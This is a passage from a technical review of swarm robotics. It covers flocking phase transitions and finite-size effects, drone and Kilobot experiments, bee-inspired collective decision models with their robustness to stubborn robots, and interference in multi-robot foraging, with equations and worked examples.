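Martin, Spera and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion*, argue that the transition is generally abrupt here too. A band can start when one patch of a flock is by chance slightly better aligned than the rest. Its agents move together, so they pile up ahead of the patch and thin out behind it. If the tendency to align depends on density, this strengthens alignment on one side of the patch, and the patch grows into a travelling band. When agents choose neighbours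 by rank, equations for the average behaviour contain no such dependence on density. Martin and colleagues added weak random fluctuations to these equations and calculated that the fluctuations bring the dependence back.

The dependence is weak, however, and the system size needed to see a band is inversely proportional to its strength. If the dependence is half as strong, the square must be twice as wide, which takes four times as many agents at the same density. This would explain why earlier simulations had found no jump. Martin and colleagues' theory agreed with simulations of agents that can drift only left or right, whether they aligned with a fixed number of nearest neighbours or with their Voronoi neighbours. (An agent's cell contains all the points closer to it than to any other agent, and its Voronoi neighbours are the agents whose cells border its own.) But the researchers could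 not produce bands in the Vicsek model with Voronoi neighbours.

Packard and Sussman (2024), in *Banded phases in topological flocks*, found bands in simulations of 1.28 to 2.56 million agents on graphics processors. The bands appeared with a time step of 0.005. With the traditional step of 1, they did not appear, and the transition between order and disorder looked gradual. Robots also update at intervals, so the update rate is probably as much a part of a robot's local rule as its alignment strength.

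| How agents choose neighbours and err | Looks gradual | Jump or bands appear |
|---|---|---|
| By distance, errors in steering (Chaté and colleagues) | About 8,000 agents | Above about 33,000 agents |
| By distance, errors in perception (Chaté and colleagues) | Only in small groups | Jump at about 8,000 agents; bands at about 2,000 in a sparser group |
| Voronoi neighbours, small time steps (Packard and Sussman) | Not reported | 1.28 million agents |

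The evidence now favours an abrupt transition in very large groups. Martin and colleagues call it well established when agents choose neighbours by distance, and a known mechanism explains it. For very slow agents, the evidence is still mostly theory and extrapolation from faster agents.

### What a small swarm can hide

Very few robot swarms come near these sizes. The thousand Kilobots are far below the 33,000 agents at which the basic Vicsek model starts to show its jump. The dispute still seems to matter in practice, because the table's second row describes a more realistic kind of error for robots. A robot that misjudges its neighbours' headings because of a noisy sensor or a lost message has extrinsic noise, and with this noise bands appeared among about 2,000 agents. Real swarms also have errors that the model leaves out, so it cannot predict the size at which a particular swarm would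 jump.

It is safer to treat a smooth curve of order against noise from a small swarm as weak evidence about a larger one, because the smoothness could be a finite-size effect. Suppose a designer measures order in fifty robots at several noise levels and finds that it declines gradually. If the designer then expects a gradual decline to give early warning in a swarm of five thousand, the warning may not come, and the threshold may be at a different noise level.

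Large flocks are also uneven in ways that don't appear in small ones. Chaté and colleagues found unusually large variations in density even well inside the ordered state, where there are no bands. If agents were scattered independently, the typical variation in the number inside a patch would grow with the square root of the average number. In the simulated flocks, it grew roughly as the average number to the power 0.8. A patch with a hundred times as many agents would then have about 40 times the variation, instead of 10 times. A swarm that has to cover an area evenly might therefore leave gaps even when its agents are well aligned.

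### Why fluctuations peak near the threshold

Well inside the ordered state, an agent that strays soon turns back because its neighbours share a direction. Noise quickly wipes out any chance agreement when the group is well inside the disordered state. Near the threshold, alignment and noise almost balance, so a chance deviation lasts longer and can spread from neighbour to neighbour before it dies out. This makes the whole group's order rise and fall.

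Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, measure these swings with a quantity called polarization susceptibility:

χ = N(⟨φ²⟩ − ⟨φ⟩²)

The part in brackets is the variance of the order parameter over time. Multiplying by N makes groups of different sizes comparable, because the average of many independent headings varies less than the average of a few. For independent random headings, χ is about 0.21 in a group of almost any size. Ten robots that spend half their time at φ = 0.9 and half at φ = 0.3 have a variance of 0.09 and χ = 0.9. If they instead split their time equally between φ = 0.90 and φ = 0.94, χ is 0.004.

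The name comes from a result in physics, which links the size of a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small outside push. A group that is easily moved by its own noise is also easily moved by a predator or a new signal. The result was derived for systems in equilibrium, which flocks are not, but Verdoucq and colleagues cite simulations of fish schools in which it also held. Some biologists suspect that animal groups benefit from staying near a threshold for this reason. Aldana and colleagues describe a version of this idea in which fish under attack adjust their behaviour to bring the school close to the transition. They point out that it depends on the transition being gradual, because otherwise correlations do not extend across an entire large school.

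The same property makes a swarm harder to predict. Vicsek and colleagues had errors of around 5% in their largest groups near the threshold, even after five runs from different starts, because the order settled slowly and fluctuated widely. In the simulation by Aldana and colleagues, at a noise level just below the jump, the order parameter switched repeatedly between two different values as bands formed and dissolved. A short trial would record only one of these values, and a second might record the other. Testing near a threshold therefore requires longer runs, and more of them, than testing elsewhere.

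### Ten drones and an intruder

To look for a transition in real machines, Verdoucq and colleagues flew ten 500-gram quadrotor drones near Bordeaux in April 2025. The drones flew inside a virtual arena 50 metres across, in winds of around 20 km/h with gusts up to 33. Each drone adjusted its course in response to the two neighbours that influenced it most at that moment. One part of the rule turned it to align with their headings, and another turned it towards them, or away if they were too close. A constant called a gain set the strength of each part.

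In these flights the team held the attraction gain at 0.5 and raised the alignment gain from 0.025 to 0.4, by 0.025 every minute. They added no noise, so the disorder came from wind and delayed messages. Each drone had its own control program, but it received positions from a ground station instead of sensing the other drones directly. The ground station also relayed the programs' commands back to the drones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the rule in real flight, but weaker evidence about a swarm that relies on its own sensors.

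At low alignment the drones milled about in a loose group, which the team calls swarming. At high alignment they flew together in one direction, which it calls schooling. In such a small group, random headings give an average polarization φ of about ½√(π/N) rather than 0, which is 0.28 for ten drones and 0.20 for twenty.

Polarization fluctuated most in the critical region between the two states, which lay between alignment gains of 0.05 and 0.075 in simulation and between 0.1 and 0.2 in flight. In simulation, polarization levelled off once the gain reached 0.1. A designer who chose that gain based on the simulation would have expected steady schooling, but the real drones would have been at the edge of the critical region. Verdoucq and colleagues think the shift came mostly from their simplified model of how a drone moves, and they attribute the extra noise in flight to wind, delays and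 lost messages. The flight data were limited, and one gain in the critical region (0.175) departed from the trend.

The threshold also depended on group size. In simulations with 20 drones instead of 10, the gain at which fluctuations peaked and the gain at which polarization levelled off both roughly doubled. The transition also became sharper, as expected from a finite-size effect. A gain that keeps 10 drones aligned could therefore leave 20 in disorder, even though each drone still responds to only two neighbours.

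When the team switched the gain between 0.075 and 0.4 every minute, the drones took about 5 seconds to line up and about 15 seconds to lose their alignment. This is probably because a high gain actively turns the drones towards one another's headings, while at a low gain their headings drift apart only as small disturbances add up. Anyone who wants to steer a swarm across a threshold would have to allow for this delay. Raising the gain can also lower polarization at first, as it did in one recorded stretch near the threshold when the gain went from 0.175 to 0.2.

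In another set of flights, an eleventh drone repeatedly flew at the centre of the group. With the alignment gain at 0.225, a frontal approach made the swarm turn together. Polarization dropped sharply and recovered within 5 to 6 seconds. To compare the states more carefully, the team ran 200 simulations for each condition:

- **Swarming.** The group spread out about twice as much as a schooling group did, but changed its velocity about half as much.
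- **Schooling.** The drones stayed close together and aligned, and avoided the intruder by changing speed and direction as a group.
- **Critical region.** The group opened up about as much as a swarming group, changed its velocity about 1.5 times as much, and recovered faster than the other two.

This supports the idea that being near a threshold helps a swarm respond. But in simulation, the intruder greatly reduced the smallest distance between drones in the critical region, while in the schooling state that distance grew by about a metre. The flight measurements were too noisy to confirm either effect. The rule protected against collisions between members of the swarm only by switching from attraction to repulsion at short range, so the most responsive setting may also have the smallest safety margin. Verdoucq and colleagues add that a sensitive swarm reacts to measurement errors and gusts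 as well as to real threats, and they recommend choosing the setting to suit the mission.

### Nineteen Kilobots and a periodic leader

Dizenhaus, De Simone and Patterson (2025), in *Anonymous leadership and stochastic resonance in collectives of self-propelled robots*, studied a different kind of order, in which robots rotate in the same direction. They put 19 Kilobots in a round arena with a radius of 15 cm, each turning either clockwise or counterclockwise. Once a second, each robot picked two of its received messages at random. If both came from robots turning the other way, it reversed. Otherwise it reversed with a small probability p, which acted as the noise. The order parameter was the average direction of rotation, which is 1 if all turn counterclockwise and −1 if all turn clockwise.

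Each run lasted an hour. At p = 0.02 the group turned clockwise throughout. At 0.08 it reversed spontaneously about five minutes into the 20 minutes shown, at 0.14 it reversed more often, and at 0.20 the robots never settled on a direction. Average order fell steadily as p rose, but order fluctuated most at intermediate values of p.

Some arithmetic shows why the threshold might lie near 0.2. Suppose that a very large number of robots mix freely and that a share x of them turn counterclockwise. A clockwise robot then reverses with probability p + (1 − p)x², because x² is the chance that both messages come from counterclockwise robots. The corresponding formula for counterclockwise robots has (1 − x)² in place of x². Combining the two gives the change in x per second:

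(2x − 1)[(1 − p)x(1 − x) − p]

When the group is almost evenly split, x(1 − x) is about ¼. A small majority then grows if (1 − p)/4 is larger than p, that is, when p is below 0.2. Above that value, random reversals shrink the majority. The hour-long runs fit this, though the calculation ignores crowding and collisions. It also cannot give an exact threshold for a group of 19, because chance can reverse the majority, as it did at p = 0.08.

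The team then added a robot that ignored its neighbours and reversed direction every 30, 100 or 300 seconds. Its messages carried no more weight than any other robot's. At p = 0.02 it had a negligible effect because the other robots agreed too strongly, and at p = 0.20 noise masked its influence. At intermediate values the group followed it to some extent and switched direction more regularly than before.

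Longer simulations suggested that the group followed best when the leader's interval roughly matched how long the group would have kept one direction on its own. Physicists call this stochastic resonance, an effect in which a moderate amount of noise makes a system respond more strongly to a weak regular signal. An operator might use this effect to guide a swarm with a single robot. But the other robots could not tell a leader from a faulty robot, so a broken or hostile one with the right interval could presumably have the same influence.

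For a given p, average order was about the same with and without the leader. The difference showed up in the fluctuations and in how closely the group's direction matched the leader's. Monitoring only how well the robots agreed would have missed that one of them was influencing when they changed direction.

### Linked robots that settle into one rhythm

Thresholds of this kind also occur among robots that cannot move around. For *Wave coarsening drives time crystallization in active solids* (2025), Veenstra, Binysh and colleagues built a flat honeycomb of 37 robotic cells. *Nature* published the work in October 2026, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Vibrating material organises itself into a single beat* (2026). Each cell acts only on local information, but the honeycomb is not a swarm in the usual sense because its cells are permanently joined to their neighbours.

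A cell consists of three elastic hexagons with sensors, motors and a small circuit board. Squeezing one hexagon makes the motors squeeze the next one clockwise and stretch the next one anticlockwise. The influence is therefore non-reciprocal, meaning that one hexagon's effect on another differs from the effect in return. A single constant sets the strength of this influence. If the constant is below a threshold, the material stays at rest. Above the threshold, a nudge makes each cell vibrate around 30 times a second.

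Longer waves then grew more slowly, over a few seconds, and drowned out the vibrations of individual cells, and one wave travelled round the edge. Eventually the whole sheet moved back and forth in a single steady rhythm. Veenstra and colleagues explain this by feedback. As the waves grow, the motors' effect weakens relative to the stiffness of the material, which favours longer waves. Those grow in turn until they are as long as the sheet, so the size of the group limits how long the waves can get.

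The common rhythm depended on the lubricated glass under the sheet. Without the lubricant, friction halted the process partway, and the sheet kept cycling through shorter waves instead of moving as one, although the rule in every cell was the same.

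## Collective decisions: how one interaction rule separates agreement from deadlock

A flock only has to agree on a common direction, but many other tasks require the group to agree on the best option, such as which fire to fight first or which field most needs treatment. Researchers call this the best-of-n problem. The swarm must choose among n options of different quality, and each robot can judge quality only roughly. The swarm succeeds when a large enough majority, or quorum, backs the best option. It can fail by agreeing on a worse option or by staying split between options, which is called deadlock.

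The best-studied solution comes from honeybees. When a colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the queen and must find a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to recruit other scouts with a waggle dance. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout that meets a bee dancing for a different site may give it a stop signal, and a bee that receives several of these becomes uncommitted again. In 2012 the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues published a mathematical model of the process. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, then analysed how the strength of the stop signal affects the outcome, and roboticists have since adapted the model for robot swarms.

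### The bee model

Each robot is either uncommitted or committed to option A or option B. Four kinds of event change its state:

- **Discovery.** An uncommitted robot finds an option by itself and commits to it.
- **Recruitment.** A committed robot wins over an uncommitted one.
- **Abandonment.** A committed robot gives up its option without any outside influence.
- **Cross-inhibition.** A robot committed to one option makes a robot committed to the other option uncommitted.

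A mean-field model follows only the share of the swarm in each state. It assumes that robots mix freely, so that any robot is equally likely to meet any other, and that the swarm is so large that chance averages out. Let a and b be the shares committed to A and B, and u the uncommitted share, so that a + b + u = 1. Suppose that both options have the same quality v. Good options attract robots faster and lose them more slowly, so the model sets the rates of discovery and recruitment to v and the rate of abandonment to 1/v. Cross-inhibition has a constant rate s. Then

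da/dt = vu + vua − a/v − sab

The four terms are discovery, recruitment, abandonment and cross-inhibition, in that order. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped.

To find out whether a split swarm stays split, subtract one equation from the other. Discovery and cross-inhibition cancel, because they add or remove the same number of robots on both sides. This leaves an equation for the lead, d = a − b:

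dd/dt = (vu − 1/v) d

A small lead therefore grows if u is larger than 1/v² and shrinks otherwise, so whether the swarm can decide depends on how many robots are uncommitted.

At the threshold, u is exactly 1/v², and the two sides share the rest equally, so each has x = (v² − 1)/(2v²). An evenly split swarm holds steady when each side's gains equal its losses:

vu + vux − x/v − sx² = 0

With u = 1/v², recruitment and abandonment both equal x/v and cancel, which leaves 1/v = sx². Solving for s gives the critical rate of cross-inhibition:

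s* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

For v = 3 this is 108/64, or about 1.69. A swarm with s = 1.6 stays split and one with s = 1.8 settles on one option, although s is only an eighth larger and the program is otherwise the same. In the evenly split state, the share of uncommitted robots rises only slightly, from about 10.8% at s = 1.6 to about 11.5% at s = 1.8, crossing the critical 11.1%.

Cross-inhibition removes equal numbers of robots from both sides, but it still breaks the deadlock because it increases the supply of uncommitted robots. Each side recruits from this supply in proportion to its size, so the larger side regains more robots than it lost.

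A swarm can favour one option without reaching consensus. At s = 1.8, the model settles with about 56% of the robots on one option, 33% on the other and 11% uncommitted. A lead initially takes about 53 units of time to double, whereas an uninhibited robot would keep its commitment for only 3 units on average. To get 80% of the swarm to commit to one option, s has to be about 4.7. No value of s raises that share above 89%, because abandonment keeps a ninth of the swarm uncommitted.

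### When deadlock is useful

The threshold falls as quality rises, from about 3.6 for two options of quality 2 to about 0.9 for two options of quality 5. At s = 1.8, a swarm therefore stays split between two options of quality 2 but picks one of two options of quality 5 at random. If v is 1 or less, the swarm stays split however strong the cross-inhibition is.

Pais and colleagues see this deadlock as an advantage when the two sites are equally poor, because uncommitted scouts can keep looking while the swarm waits. In their simulations, the swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until a better third one appeared, then chose it. If nothing better appears, the swarm can gradually raise s until it crosses the threshold and chooses one of the two.

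Raising s strengthens cross-inhibition, which increases the smallest difference in quality that the swarm can reliably detect, so it may treat a better option and a slightly worse one as equals. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* reports a similar trade-off. When the response to stop signals is not proportional to their number, the swarm reaches a stronger consensus sooner but identifies the best option less often.

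*Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) shows that, with the rates above, a swarm cannot break a deadlock among more than two equally good options. Their solution was to make cross-inhibition depend on quality too, and to adjust the ratio of interactions (recruitment and inhibition) to events a bee goes through alone (discovery and abandonment). For three options of quality 5, the swarm stayed deadlocked at a ratio of 1 and always decided at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 3, deadlock and decision were both stable, so the swarm remained undecided unless chance pushed it far enough towards one option. The ratio that guarantees a decision grows with the square of the number of options.

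### From shares of a swarm to a robot's program

An engineer needs to convert the swarm's rates into probabilities for one robot, and *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) shows how. If a robot updates every τ seconds, the probability of an event at each update is the event's rate multiplied by τ. For example, a discovery rate of 0.5 per second and an update every 0.1 seconds give a probability of 0.05. If half the robots are too busy to interact at any moment, the others need twice the probability of recruitment and inhibition to produce the same group behaviour.

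The whole swarm can agree only if the abandonment rate is zero, but it might then agree on the worse option and stay there. Reina and colleagues found that consensus on the worse option, B, is stable whenever A's discovery rate is lower than the sum of B's discovery and recruitment rates. If discovery and recruitment rates are proportional to quality and B is 85% as good as A, the designer can rule out a stable wrong consensus only by making recruitment less than about 18% as strong as discovery. The robots then have to rely mostly on their own discoveries, which gives up much of the benefit of recruiting.

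### Direct switching and cross-inhibition

Direct switching, also called the voter rule, is a simpler alternative to the bees' method. A robot that hears a different opinion from a random neighbour adopts it at once. In the weighted voter rule, each robot broadcasts its opinion for a time proportional to the quality it has measured for that option, which favours good options. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a different opinion drops its own and becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots adopt a neighbour's opinion.

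Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, compared the two when some of the information robots receive does not come from honest neighbours. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*. The team considered three sources of such "asocial" information: stubborn robots that always broadcast the same opinion, tampered messages, and robots that occasionally go by what they see instead of what they hear. In a mean-field model, all three have the same effect. Let ε be the probability that an update uses asocial information, and β the share of that information that favours A. With five stubborn robots in a swarm of 100, ε is 0.05.

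For direct switching, with qualities q_A and q_B, the equation is

da/dt = (1 − ε)(q_A − q_B)ab + ε(β − a)

If the options are equally good, the first term disappears and the share backing A drifts towards β. Asocial information that favours neither option, however rare, therefore pulls the swarm to an even split. If the options differ a little, the result depends on the balance between the two terms. For qualities of 0.52 and 0.48, with β = 0.52, the equation gives a 68% majority for the better option at ε = 0.05 and only 56% at ε = 0.2.

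Cross-inhibition behaves differently because a lead reinforces itself. If both options have quality 1 and the asocial information is unbiased, the lead grows at the rate (1 − ε)u − ε/2, where u is the uncommitted fraction of the swarm. In an even split, u is 1/3, so the split is unstable when (1 − ε)/3 > ε/2, or ε < 0.4. Zakir and colleagues report about the same limit.

They tested these predictions with Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles, where the swarm had to agree on a colour and the more common colour was the better one. Each robot spent about 100 seconds on average estimating the quality of its current colour, then broadcast it for up to about 40 seconds, depending on the estimate. It then read one message from a neighbour or, with probability ε, used the colour of the tile underneath it. Uncommitted robots stayed silent for about 30 seconds before updating. The team simulated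 100 robots for 110 minutes, with 50 runs for each value of ε.

| Rule | Tiles | Asocial information at which a clear majority still forms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | 50% red, 50% blue | Almost none |
| Direct switching | 52% red, 48% blue | Up to about 5% of updates |
| Direct switching | 55% red, 45% blue | Up to about 10% |
| Cross-inhibition, where a conflicting tile makes a robot uncommitted | Any of these | Up to about 40% |
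| Cross-inhibition, where a robot adopts the tile's colour at once | Any of these | Up to about 17% |

The team also separated quality from tile colour, so that the better option could be the harder one to find. With ε at 0.05 and the worse option 92% as good as the better one, direct switching split the swarm evenly when about three quarters of the asocial information favoured the worse option. Cross-inhibition always produced a majority, though sometimes for the worse option.

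The evidence from real robots is thinner. The team ran 24 trials with 50 Kilobots on a one-metre square, three for each combination of rule, quality difference and bias. Each trial started with 25 robots on either side and ended when 70% had agreed for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The results followed the trends in the models, with small departures near full consensus, probably because some robots got stuck at the walls. Three trials are too few to estimate how often a rule fails. The only asocial information the robots used was what they gathered themselves, so only the equations support extending the results to stubborn robots and hacked messages. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence may hide differences in small or unevenly spread swarms.

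### Speed, accuracy and some useful noise

Cross-inhibition was faster than direct switching in most conditions, and its advantage was largest when asocial information favoured the worse option. The true gap is probably larger, because the average decision time excludes runs that never reached a quorum. In simulations of 50 to 400 robots, decision time stayed nearly constant under cross-inhibition but grew with swarm size under direct switching. These simulations did not include the physical crowding that comes with more robots.

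Without asocial information, direct switching usually picks the better option more often. Zakir and colleagues counted a run as accurate if 75% of the swarm backed the best option at any point before the time limit. Once some updates are asocial, this measure overstates how well direct switching performs, because the swarm hovers around a slim majority for the better option and occasionally passes 75% by chance before falling back.

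Under cross-inhibition, a moderate amount of asocial information (ε) can improve accuracy. Without it, a consensus on either option is stable, so a swarm that starts off towards the worse option stays there. As ε rises, the consensus on the worse option becomes unstable and only the better one remains. Zakir and colleagues attribute the improvement to this change in stability, not merely to noise moving the swarm away from the worse option. Accuracy peaks when the wrong consensus disappears, and beyond that point more asocial information only weakens the majority.

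Both rules do worse with more options. When the team compared two, three and five options with unbiased asocial information, majorities under direct switching shrank markedly as options were added, even when ε was below 0.1. When ε was below about 0.15, cross-inhibition still performed well, but adding options lowered the value at which it deadlocked.

The choice between the rules depends partly on who acts on the result. Zakir and colleagues suggest that direct switching could suit a swarm that reports to a human operator, because the operator can see from a slim majority that the choice is close. A swarm that has to act alone benefits more from a quick decision, even if it sometimes picks the second-best option.

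### Why a shorter range can help

In these experiments the right answer stayed the same. A swarm that monitors a forest fire also has to switch sites when a more urgent one appears. At first only a few robots know about the new site, and almost all the others are committed to the old one.

Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, tested how far robots should be able to communicate in this situation. They put 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square, all initially committed to a blue site of quality 0.6. The arena also had a red site of quality 0.8 and a third site of quality 0.4. Each robot's estimate of quality had a typical error of 0.1. The robots used cross-inhibition, but a newly recruited robot also had to visit a site and measure its quality before recruiting others. A "compare" rule let a committed robot switch to a better site if it came across one.

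In one condition, messages travelled about 10 centimetres, so a robot would have about 1.5 neighbours on average if the swarm were evenly spread. In the other, every robot could hear the whole swarm. A run succeeded if, on average, more than 80% of the robots backed red during its last 10 minutes. All six runs with the short range succeeded, while the swarm with global communication did not adapt reliably. In simulations of simplified robots, with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, no swarm of more than 10 robots ever switched when every robot could hear every other.

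The short-range swarm also adapted to two further changes over 80 minutes. It returned to blue when the red site vanished, and moved to green when blue and green swapped qualities. An overhead camera system sent the robots their positions, simulated the sites and relayed the long-range messages. The experiment therefore tests the communication rule more than the robots' ability to work unaided.

Talamali and colleagues attribute the failure to competition among messages. A robot reads only one message at a time, so each of its m neighbours has a 1 in m chance of influencing it. Suppose one robot backs red and 49 back blue. If everyone is in range, the blue robots rarely read the red robot's messages, and the red robot reads almost only blue ones. If robots meet rarely and in small numbers, the red robot is often the only neighbour of a robot it meets. It also broadcasts more often than a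 blue robot, because its site is better, so red can spread from one neighbourhood to the next.

Their equation for direct switching shows the reversal. Suppose there are one red robot and 49 blue ones, and P is the chance per unit of time that a given pair is in range. The red robot converts blue ones at the rate 0.8 × 49P/(1 + 49P), and the blue robots convert the red one at the rate 49 × 0.6 × P/(1 + P). When P is 0.001, these rates are 0.037 and 0.029, so red tends to grow. When P is 0.1, they are 0.66 and 2.7, so red tends to die out. The red robot's rate can never exceed 0.8, however many robots hear it, while all 49 blue robots can recruit.

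Talamali and colleagues add that the usual mean-field model, which has no such ceiling, would not predict this effect. That is true for direct switching, where red would gain 0.8 × 49P and lose 0.6 × 49P, so it would always win. It seems less true for cross-inhibition, which the Kilobots used. Even without a ceiling, the cross-inhibition equations predict that a swarm will stay stuck on blue if robots meet far more often than they discover sites. This is because a blue robot that hears about red only becomes undecided, and the next message it hears will probably be for blue. The experiment is good evidence that a long communication range can prevent adaptation, but competition among messages may be only part of the reason.

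In the simulations, swarms adapted fastest at an intermediate communication range and slowly at very short ones. Packing more robots into the same space had the same effect as lengthening the range, so adding robots to a swarm that adapts well could stop it from adapting. Long ranges are better when robots only need to pass news along and not vote on it. Robots with perfect sensors adapted fastest with no communication.

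The swarms also needed a larger improvement before moving when their current site was better. This pattern is not written into any robot's rule, because under the compare rule a robot checks only whether the difference in quality exceeds a fixed minimum.

A swarm that an informed minority can easily convert may also be easy to mislead, because a stubborn robot that backs a bad site sends the same kind of message as an honest one that has just found a good site. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers*, found that robots that pool many neighbours' opinions at each step normally decide faster, and resist stubborn robots better, than robots that copy one neighbour. In Talamali and colleagues' design, a recruit must inspect the site before it recruits others, which gives some protection against false reports as long as the recruit's sensors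 work.

### Where the averages fail

Mean-field models leave out chance, and small groups have a lot of it. Take direct switching with no asocial information, in a freely mixing swarm that starts evenly split between A and a B that is 92% as good. The averages say that A always wins. But opinions change one robot at a time, and each change favours A by odds of only 1 to 0.92. The standard formula for such a random walk gives the chance that the whole swarm ends up on B:

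0.92^(N/2) / (1 + 0.92^(N/2))

The chance that the swarm agrees on the worse option is about 40% for 10 robots, 11% for 50 and 1.5% for 100. Once all the robots agree, there is no different opinion left to copy, so the mistake is permanent. If the two options are equally good, the averages predict no change, and chance alone decides which one the swarm chooses.

Cross-inhibition has a similar problem, because swarms that use it can settle on the worse option. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, where the worse option was 82% as good as the better one, evenly split swarms of 200 robots chose it less often than swarms of 50, because chance has less influence on a large group. A larger swarm does not help if most of its robots already back the worse option, since consensus on that option is stable even when random fluctuations are averaged out.

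Chance also makes the deadlock threshold harder to detect. For v = 3, a lead in the model shrinks by about 1% per unit of time at s = 1.6 and grows by about 1% at s = 1.8. In a group of 50, random recruitments and inhibitions would probably hide this difference, so a few trials could not show which side of the threshold the group was on. A swarm can also pass a quorum briefly without having settled, so Talamali and colleagues counted a decision only if the majority lasted.

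Real robots also do not mix freely. Kilobots move at about a centimetre per second and communicate only with nearby robots, so patches of agreement form, and robots inside them keep hearing the same opinion. In the model, two robots on opposite sides of the arena are as likely to meet as two neighbours. Reina, Bose and Trianni (2018), in *Effects of Spatiality on Value-Sensitive Decisions Made by Robot Swarms*, ran the bee model on 150 Kilobots without correcting for this difference. They report that the swarm matched some of the model's predictions but departed from others because of spatial constraints.

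A model that assumes free mixing cannot show how the pattern of connections affects the outcome, so Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, put the network into the equations. They gave each agent an opinion that is positive for A, negative for B and zero if undecided. An inertia term pulls the opinion back towards zero, and a social term pulls it towards the opinions of the agent's neighbours. If no agent has a preference of its own, deadlock is stable until the social term becomes stronger than the inertia, and as soon as it does, the agents move to a unanimous choice. Gray and colleagues proved that this threshold is the same for every fixed network in which each agent can influence every other through some chain of neighbours.

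That proof doesn't cover a swarm like the Kilobots, whose neighbours change as they move. It also assumes that agents can sense how strongly their neighbours hold an opinion, whereas a Kilobot in these experiments broadcasts only which option it supports.

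## Crowding and faults: when every robot works and the group does not

The decision models in the previous section treat robots as points that never get in one another's way. Real robots take up space, and most follow a rule to stop and turn when something comes too close. The rule is right for each robot, but as crowding increases it takes up more of every robot's time, so the group's work slows down although nothing has broken. Roboticists call this interference.

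The usual test case is foraging, in which robots search an arena for small objects, often discs called pucks, and carry them to a home area. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, first looked at robots that only had to pick pucks up. Larger groups always collected more in total, but less per robot. Bringing the pucks home makes crowding worse, because every robot has to pass through the same small area. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, found in simulations of one to ten robots and 20 pucks that adding robots shortened the job up to a certain group size and lengthened it beyond that.

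### Counting the robots that search, carry and avoid

Their model counts how many robots are searching, homing (carrying a puck home) or avoiding a collision. It is a mean-field model, so it assumes that robots mix freely. The version below simplifies it in two ways so that it can be solved by hand. Someone replaces each delivered puck, so that m pucks always lie in the arena, and each trip home takes a fixed time apart from the avoidance manoeuvres, whereas the original also lengthens the trip as the group grows. Let S be the number of robots searching, H the number homing, and Aₛ and Aₕ the numbers that have interrupted a search or a trip home to avoid another robot. For N robots,

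dS/dt = H/h + Aₛ/τ − pmS − r(N − 1)S

dH/dt = pmS + Aₕ/τ − H/h − q(N − 1)H

dAₛ/dt = r(N − 1)S − Aₛ/τ

dAₕ/dt = q(N − 1)H − Aₕ/τ

p is the rate at which a searching robot finds any one puck, h is the time it needs to carry a puck home, and τ is the time one avoidance manoeuvre takes. A searching robot comes across any one other robot at the rate r, and a homing robot does so at the rate q. Each term is the rate at which robots switch from one activity to another. For example, pmS is the number of searching robots that find a puck each second, so it is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second.

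Once the numbers settle, every rate of change is zero. The last two equations then show that each second of searching costs r(N − 1)τ seconds of avoiding, and each second of homing costs q(N − 1)τ. The average time one robot needs per puck is therefore

T = (1/pm)[1 + r(N − 1)τ] + h[1 + q(N − 1)τ]

and the group delivers N/T pucks per second.

Lerman and colleagues set the rate at which a robot finds each puck at p = 0.015 per second. The rate at which it meets each other robot was r = 0.04 per second while searching and q = 0.08 per second while carrying a puck home. They made q larger because robots crowd together near home. The trip home takes h = 16 seconds, and avoiding another robot takes τ, which starts at 3 seconds. With 20 pucks, a lone robot needs 3.3 seconds to find one and 16 to deliver it, or 19.3 in all, and the formula for the time each robot takes per puck in a group of N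 becomes T = 19.3 + 1.41τ(N − 1).

In the simulations, manoeuvres took longer in larger groups, because a robot that turned away from one neighbour often met another and had to turn again. Lerman and colleagues therefore let the manoeuvre time, τ, rise steadily with group size. The table assumes, for illustration, that each additional robot adds 0.3 seconds to τ. If every manoeuvre took 3 seconds regardless of crowding, output would climb towards about 14 pucks a minute and never fall.

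| Robots | Seconds per manoeuvre | Seconds per puck for one robot | Share of time spent avoiding | Pucks per minute for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | 19 | 0% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 24 | 19% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 36 | 46% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 51 | 62% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 92 | 79% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 253 | 92% | 4.7 |

A group of six robots delivers the most, although each robot spends most of its time avoiding the others. Twenty robots deliver slightly less than two robots do. An operator who sees only that output is low cannot tell whether the group has too few robots or too many, and adding robots to a group that is already too large lowers output further.

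The best group size also depends on the avoidance rule. If every manoeuvre takes half as long, the best size rises from six robots to nine, and peak output rises to about 10.8 pucks a minute.

The layout of the arena matters too. Lerman and colleagues compared their results with those of another team, whose robots finished faster in proportion to their number, with no peak. Lerman's team thinks this was because the other team put home in the middle of the arena, where robots can approach from all sides, while their own was at the edge.

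A follow-up to this kind of model, *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021), compared predicted numbers of homing and avoiding robots with experimental results. The predictions agreed well when the objects were arranged regularly. In lopsided layouts without convenient clusters, they often fell outside the margin of error but still followed the trend.

Hamann (2012), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, takes a shortcut and fits a curve directly to output. The curve is proportional to

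N^b · e^(cN)

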